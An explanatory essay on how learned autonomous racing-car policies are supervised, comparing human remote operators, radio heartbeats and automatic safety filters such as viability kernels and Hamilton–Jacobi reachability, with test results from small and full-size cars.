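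A team in the Abu Dhabi league, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gives learning a larger role. In *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026) combine vehicle equations with a network that corrects the equations' errors, and use a second network to predict what opponents will do. Their agent generates 36 candidate trajectories, predicts the outcome of each, and picks one based on safety, feasibility and speed.

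The team's real car reached 256.3 km/h with a peak sideways acceleration of 26.8 m/s², but those runs supplied training data and tested how well the car could locate itself and other cars. The agent's 88.3% success rate in encounters with opponents comes from simulation and amounts to about one failure in nine encounters. If encounters were independent, the agent would get through ten without a failure only 29% of the time.

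At the speed and grip measured on the real car, with four metres to spare, there are 0.53 seconds to begin correcting a 5° error on a straight and 0.09 seconds for a 10° error. The earlier calculation, for an illustrative race car, gave 0.5 and 0.03 seconds.

Other cars make the judgement harder. Shan and colleagues predicted opponents' positions three seconds ahead, during which a car at 256.3 km/h travels 214 metres. Half of the final predictions were within 0.78 metres, but the average error was 2.55 metres, so a few must have been far off. Most overtaking moves a remote operator saw would be sensible, but the operator would have to spot the rare one based on a bad prediction, probably before the opponent had done anything unexpected.

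### Stopping a car by radio

With nobody in the cockpit, people can stop the car only by sending it a message, which can get lost. Engineers therefore usually have the operator's station send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and program the car to brake by itself when it misses several heartbeats in a row.

The number of missed signals the car tolerates before stopping is a compromise between avoiding needless stops and limiting how far it drives without contact. Suppose the station sends 20 signals a second and one in ten is lost at random. A car that stops after two missed signals in a row will stop needlessly about every five or six seconds. One that waits for five will do so about once every hour and a half, but it will drive for a quarter of a second without contact, or 18 metres at 256.3 km/h. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a grandstand blocks the signal,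 so the team would have to set a longer wait or install more antennas.

A heartbeat protects the car if the link breaks, but if the policy drives badly while the link is working, the operator still has to notice the error and press the button.

The software also needs a rule for how to stop, because full braking can make the car slide in a corner. The car can instead slow down along the planned path and park at the side, but only if the software that locates and steers it still works. Stopping is also riskier with other cars around. If a car brakes fully on the racing line, a car following one second behind at the same speed must begin braking equally hard within that second to avoid a collision.

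Race officials can reduce the need for quick reactions by limiting what the cars may do. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge's two-car events, one car had to hold a set speed while the other tried to pass it. The two then swapped roles, and the speed rose from round to round. Teams therefore saw how their software behaved at one speed before they risked a higher one.

Reducing speed also gives a remote operator more extra time than any plausible improvement in reflexes would. If the illustrative race car drives at 125 km/h instead of 250, its time budget at 5° rises from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds, even if the loss of downforce cuts its grip from 20 to 12 m/s². However, the car then learns nothing about driving at 250 km/h, and its runs provide no evidence of how it would perform at that speed.

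### Two failures on the track

The best-known crash happened in October 2020 in Roborace, a series for autonomous electric cars. One car pulled away from a standing start, turned sharply right and hit the pit wall. Its team explained that the steering command had earlier become "not a number", the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation, and that the steering had locked to the right. The software had planned a correct path and was trying to steer left.

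Probably no one could have stopped the car once it moved. A car that accelerates at 5 m/s² covers five metres in 1.4 seconds, so an operator would have had little time to see the turn and press a button, even though the car was still slow. A check before the start would have been much more likely to work, because software can detect an invalid number at once and the operator can refuse to release the car. The fault was in how the software handled a control signal and did not involve a learned policy, but a learned policy that sends its commands through the same kind of software could fail in the same way.

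The Abu Dhabi league had a different problem in its first race, in April 2024. A car spun, and race control issued a yellow flag, which the cars receive as a digital signal and which forbids overtaking. This slowed the race safely, but the software had no permitted way past the stationary car, so the cars behind it stopped. A person had to resolve the situation, and had plenty of time to do so because the cars were at a standstill.

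## Automatic supervisors in place of the human

An automatic supervisor is software that replaces a policy's unsafe commands. It works in milliseconds and does not get tired, so it could answer the criticism that people are too slow. Evans and colleagues also offer it as an answer to the criticism about autonomy. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained had to learn from human decisions which actions were unsafe, while the supervisor that Evans and colleagues built calculates this from a map of the track and a model of the car.

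### Simulate, check, replace

In a 2022 study by Evans and colleagues, software checks the policy's steering command ten times a second. It uses the command and the car's position and heading to calculate where the car will be one time step later, then looks up that state in a stored set of safe states. If the state is in the set, the car carries out the policy's command. Otherwise, the car carries out a command from a pure-pursuit controller that steers it back towards the centre line.

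The software checks only one step ahead, which is enough if every state in the stored set has at least one action that leads to another state in the set. This property is called recursive feasibility, and it means that a car that starts in the set can stay in it forever. A set of all the positions on the track would not have this property, because it would include inevitable collision states.

### The viability kernel

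The largest set with this property is the viability kernel. To find it, the researchers start with every state on the drivable track and repeatedly delete the states from which the car has no way to remain in the set:

$$K^0 = K_{\text{track}}, \qquad K^{i+1} = \{\,x \in K^i : F(x) \cap K^i \neq \varnothing\,\}$$

Here $F(x)$ contains the states the car can reach from $x$ in one step, one for each available steering angle. A round keeps $x$ if at least one state in $F(x)$ is still in the set. The calculation ends when a round removes no states.

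A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose a straight track is five cells wide, and at each step the car moves sideways by a whole number of cells, from −3 (left) to +3 (right). Just before each step, steering can change that number by at most 1. The distance along the track makes no difference, so there are 5 × 7 = 35 states. The table covers cars moving straight ahead or to the right. Cars moving to the left give the mirror image.

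| Sideways movement | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or +1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| +2 | safe | safe | safe | safe | deleted in round 1 |
| +3 | safe | safe | deleted in round 2 | deleted in round 1 | deleted in round 1 |

A car in cell 5 moving at +2 can slow only to +1, which still takes it off the track, so the first round deletes that state. A car in cell 3 at +3 can slow to +2 and land in cell 5, which is on the track, so its state survives the first round. The second round deletes it because the car would then be in cell 5 at +2, a state already deleted. This car cannot avoid leaving the track, even though it is still in the middle. The third round deletes nothing, leaving 27 of the 35 states.

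For the real car, Evans and colleagues divided the map into squares 2.5 cm wide, the heading into 41 segments and the steering range into nine angles. If the 41 segments cover a full circle, each spans almost 9°, which is more than the 5° heading error in the earlier time-budget examples. The guarantee strictly holds only at the grid points, and the real car is nearly always between them.

### Two laps on a real car

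Evans and colleagues trained a policy on an F1TENTH car from random starting values, with no simulator training. The policy received a penalty of 1 for each intervention and no other reward. Each intervention ended the episode, so a lap could contain many episodes and nobody had to carry the car back to the start.

The car drove at a constant 2 m/s and stopped after every 20 steps so that its computer could update the network. At first the policy rarely chose a safe steering angle. After about 400 steps it needed much less correction. Training ended without a crash after two laps, or about 800 steps. It took about ten minutes, of which about 80 seconds were driving.

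The researchers then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the real car, the supervised policy completed a lap in 32.5 seconds. The simulator-trained policy took 35.5 seconds, swerved from side to side, and nearly hit the boundary several times. The supervised policy also drove a shorter and smoother path on a second track that was new to both policies.

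Much of the supervised policy's advantage on the real car may come from its different reward and shorter episodes, rather than from where it trained. Evans and colleagues conclude that training on the car bypasses the gap between simulation and reality. But in their own results, the supervised policy also steered far less than the other policy when both drove in the simulator, where there was no gap to bypass, averaging 0.03 radians against 0.30.

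A separate comparison in simulation used scaled-down versions of four Formula 1 circuits, again at 2 m/s. The policies with a supervisor were trained for 6,000 steps and the ordinary policies for 40,000. On the Monaco circuit, the supervised policies completed 95% of their test laps alone, and the ordinary policies completed 70%.

### Adding speed and friction

Under the equal-grip rule, 2 m/s in a 1/10-scale car corresponds to about 23 km/h in a full-size one, so the real-car experiment provides little evidence about racing. In their 2023 study, Evans and colleagues let the policy choose its speed, up to 6 m/s (about 68 km/h at full size), but they tested this policy only in a simulator.

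A car that changes speed needs a larger kernel, because a position that is safe at 2 m/s may be hopeless at 6. It also has to stay within the grip of its tyres. The researchers allowed only combinations of speed $v$ and steering angle $\delta$ that satisfy

$$\frac{v^2\tan|\delta|}{L} < b\,g$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles, $b$ the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. With their values of 0.33 metres for $L$ and 0.523 for $b$, the car can use its full steering range of about 23° at 2 m/s but less than 3° at 6 m/s. Friction hardly restricts the slow car, and it restricts the fast one severely.

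The resulting kernels cover between 225 and 559 million states per track and take up 200 to 600 megabytes. About 44% to 45% of the states are safe. The software calculates the kernels before the car drives, so during driving it only has to look up whether a state is safe.

The researchers tested the supervisor with the worst driver they could think of, a program that chose speeds and steering angles at random. The supervisor replaced about three quarters of the commands, and the car completed 50 laps of each of the four tracks without a crash. But the simulator and the supervisor used the same kind of car model, so the test could not reveal an error in the model. A more informative test added errors to the car's position readings. When the errors had a standard deviation of up to 20 cm, the car crashed on only one lap. At 60 cm, it crashed on most of them.

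Policies trained with this supervisor needed 10,000 steps instead of 50,000. On the Austrian circuit, the supervisor intervened at about half of the first 3,000 steps, or about five times a second. A person who needs a second to react could not have intervened that often. Later in training, the supervisor intervened at about one step in twenty.

The policies trained with the supervisor completed every test lap at Monaco after it was removed, at a top speed of 5 m/s, while conventionally trained ones completed 45%. They were also slower on all four circuits. On a section of the Spanish circuit they mostly drove at 3 to 4 m/s, while the conventional policy held nearly full speed and swerved. The two groups had different reward formulas, so the supervisor may not fully explain the differences in safety and lap time. Still, the penalty teaches the policy to keep away from anything the supervisor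 would block. The supervisor was too cautious in corners, probably because its kernel used 0.2-second steps, while the car acted every 0.1 seconds. HACO's policy similarly learned caution from its human supervisor.

### Time to collision and online reachability

An automatic supervisor can work without a kernel calculated beforehand. According to Evans and colleagues, Bosello and colleagues trained a policy on a physical car with a much simpler rule. The software calculated the time to collision, and if it fell below a threshold, the car reversed for a fixed time before it continued learning. The car drove at a fixed speed on a simple circular track and took three hours to learn.

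One time-to-collision threshold cannot suit a wide range of speeds. A car that brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it has to start braking when the time to collision is $v/2a$. At 5 m/s², that is 0.2 seconds for a car at 2 m/s and 0.6 seconds for one at 6 m/s. A threshold set for the faster car makes the slower one brake three times as early as it needs to. A check that only measures the distance straight ahead also gives a false alarm at every corner, because the wall gets closer even when the car is about to turn correctly.

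Musau and colleagues' software predicted the car's future states while it drove, and approved an action if those states did not touch the track boundary within a set time. Evans and colleagues report that this method worked with learned controllers on a physical car at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, but it needed a lot of computation, and higher speeds leave less time for it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a similar system for a 1/10-scale car. That system used a model built from measurements of the real car and a "simplex architecture", which keeps a trusted controller ready to take over from an untrusted one.

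Online prediction doesn't require calculating a kernel for each track, but it covers only a limited time ahead. The race car in the earlier example must start braking 101 metres before a corner. At 250 km/h, software that predicts one second ahead covers only 69 metres, so it allows full speed until the car is 32 metres past the point where it had to start braking.

An automatic supervisor can check whether the car could still stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests two kinds of supervisor on simulated driving tasks. One simulates ahead to make this check, treating a stationary car as safe, and it allowed no violations. The other is a neural network that estimates safety directly. It greatly reduced violations but has no formal guarantee. The stopping rule would suit a race car alone on a track, but not one with another car close behind.

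### Crashing where it costs nothing

A policy that trains in a simulator needs no supervisor, because its crashes do no damage. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) credits Wurman and colleagues (2022) with the first learned policy to beat some of the world's best drivers in a racing game. Their result showed that a learned policy can race without human supervision, at least in a game. But the policy trained and raced in the same game, Gran Turismo, so it never had to control a real car that behaved differently from the simulated one.

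Policies trained in simulation sometimes transfer well to real miniature cars. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), a policy trained in simulation to overtake succeeded in 87% of its attempts on a physical track, compared with 56% for a policy trained only to race and 44% for a conventional method that steers for the largest gap. A failure could be a crash or just a failure to get past, but a 13% failure rate would still be alarming for more expensive cars.

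Simulation therefore delays the need for a supervisor until the first real drive, when the policy is much better, though nobody knows by how much. Remonda and colleagues' race car had trained extensively in simulation and still failed in 10 of its 32 runs on the oval. The most sensible plan is probably to train in simulation first and then on the car under supervision, so that the thousands of early errors happen in the simulator and the supervisor has to catch only those caused by the simulator's mistakes.

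### Safety filters on full-size cars

Recent papers usually call an automatic supervisor a safety filter. Many of them replace the stored list with a value function $V$, which gives each state a number:

$$V(x) = \min\{\,g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

$g(x)$ is the car's current distance from the edge of the track, negative if the car is past the edge, and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$. $V(x)$ is the smallest value this distance will ever take if the car is driven as well as possible from now on. The states with $V \ge 0$ form the viability kernel. In the grid example, a car in cell 3 at +3 has a positive $g$ and a negative $V$.

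Because this number tracks how close the car is to failure, the filter can intervene more gently as the danger grows. It also allows a neural network to replace the table. An accurate model of a car near the limit of grip needs about eight variables, and dividing each into 40 values would give 6.6 trillion states. A network can estimate $V$ without listing them all, but its estimates can be wrong. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) improved the training by concentrating on trajectories that barely stay on the track. Their lowest failure rate in simulation was still about 8%.

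Dallas and colleagues tested a filter on a real car, on an oval with 20-metre straights and bends with a 12-metre radius. A person tried to race while the filter corrected the steering and torque, taking about 3 milliseconds for each calculation. The filter slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the entry to the bends. In one bend the driver steered too little, but the car stayed on the track. In a simulation of the driver's uncorrected commands, the car ran off the track.

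The fastest of these tests comes from Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They told a professional driver to try to drive a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor. At each moment, the filter compared the driver's command with other candidates, 129 in all, and chose the one closest to the driver's that satisfied

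$$V(\text{next state}) \ \ge\ \max\{(1-\gamma\,\Delta t)\,V(\text{present state}),\ 0\}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time to the next state. With their value of 3 for $\gamma$, a car with a margin of one metre may lose it at up to 3 m/s, and a car with 10 cm left at only 0.3 m/s. The driver therefore has a free hand in the middle of the corridor and very little near the edge.

The car reached 20.8 m/s (75 km/h) and nearly 1 g, and it stayed in the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and close to the edge it usually steered in the opposite direction to the driver. Sahin and colleagues then used the filter to safeguard a conventional racing controller during timed laps. A filter trained only on other circuits also worked on the oval, where average lap times differed by just 3.1% among three versions of the filter. The need for a separate kernel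 for every track may therefore be disappearing.

| Automatic supervisor | Real vehicle | Top speed | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musau and colleagues | F1TENTH car | 1.5 m/s | Learned controllers |
| Evans and colleagues | F1TENTH car | 2 m/s | A learned policy in training |
| Dallas and colleagues | Full-size car | 13.5 m/s | A human driver |
| Sahin and colleagues | Full-size car | 20.8 m/s | A human driver and a conventional controller |

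None of the fast tests in the table involved a learned policy, let alone one in training. A filter should work regardless of where a command comes from, and a professional trying to leave the track is a harsh test, but a half-trained policy produces odder commands than a professional. The closest test of such commands at speed in the table is the random driver in the 2023 simulations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) combines learning with a filter for a drifting car, but leaves learning on a real F1TENTH car to future work.

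Tests of the new filters on small cars have been run at low speeds. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a filter used on simulated cars at up to 10 m/s also kept a physical model car from colliding for 10 laps of an unfamiliar track, but the physical car was limited to 1.5 m/s. Opponents remain a problem even in simulation. The filter in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) failed to get through 20 of 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races safely.

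### Correcting a human racing driver

Dallas and Sahin reverse the usual roles by having software guard a person. Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and Toyota Research Institute, ran the most thorough study of how people respond to this. They divided 83 people into three groups, who drove in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa with a new safety filter, a conventional one or none. The conventional filter does not intervene until the last possible moment, then takes over completely. The new one intervenes earlier and makes the smallest change that keeps the car safe. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that its corrections become firmer only near the point of no return.

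Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, far fewer than drivers without a filter. The new filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the conventional one, but its corrections were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers felt more in control with it than with the conventional filter, and not significantly less in control than those who had no help.

This arrangement suits the abilities of the person and the software better than using a human guard does. The person decides where to go and whether to attempt a pass, and the software handles what has to happen within a tenth of a second. However, Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and stop improving. The same concern applies to policies that train with a supervisor.

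### What people still have to supply

With an automatic supervisor, no one has to react to each error, but people still have to get the supervisor's inputs right. The supervisor that Evans and colleagues built needs a map of the track and a reliable estimate of the car's position on it. In their 2023 paper, they call these two requirements a key limitation of conventional racing software and praise learned policies for avoiding them, but the supervisor reintroduces both, at least until training ends. Sahin and colleagues' filter can handle a new track, but it still needs the location of the track's edges, and their car relied on high-precision satellite positioning.

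Friction is harder to determine because nobody can read it off a map. Sahin and colleagues simulated runs in which the filter assumed the wrong friction value. The table gives the share of these runs in which the car left the corridor.

| Actual friction | Assumed value 0.20 too low | Assumed value correct | Assumed value 0.20 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.72 | 17% | 0% | 73% |

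If the assumed friction is too high, the filter approves speeds that the tyres cannot manage. A value that is too low can also be unsafe, because the resulting corrections can themselves push the car out of the corridor. Errors of about 0.10 did no harm. On the real car, the researchers tried values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a dry surface with a friction of 0.92, and the car always stayed in the corridor. They did not test the larger errors that failed in simulation, or a wet track.

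People also decide what "safe" means. Sahin and colleagues measure the margin from the car's centre of gravity, so a car 1.9 metres wide could have its outer wheels almost a metre over the line and still count as contained. That is acceptable on an open skidpad, but the car would crash if it were next to a wall.

Somebody also has to stop the car when the automatic supervisor fails. Hildisch and colleagues had software to switch their policy off, and still had to end some runs themselves. If the supervisor misses one error in a thousand and a person catches half of those, only one error in two thousand leads to a crash. But that person now watches a car that almost never goes wrong, which is the job Bainbridge thought people could not do. The errors that get through will also tend to be the hard ones, such as a sudden loss of grip or a wrong position estimate, and the person has no more time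 to catch them than before. A human backup is most useful for problems that develop slowly, such as rain, worn tyres or a drifting position estimate.

### Whether the result is autonomous

Under the SAE levels, a car that relies on an automatic supervisor can be fully autonomous, because no person has to respond to a failure. The response can come from the learned policy or from other software on board. Evans and colleagues' objection to human supervision therefore does not apply to their own system, provided that nobody has to stand by in case it fails.

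In the 2023 test, a program that chose its commands at random completed 200 laps without a crash under an automatic supervisor. So safe laps with an automatic supervisor are no better evidence of how the policy would drive alone than safe laps with a good safety driver.

Testing the policy alone, as Evans and colleagues did, is harmless in a simulator. Removing a working supervisor from a full-size car at racing speed just to demonstrate autonomy would be reckless, and a team that wants to win has no reason to do it. The team can keep the supervisor, call the whole car autonomous, and report how often the supervisor had to step in.
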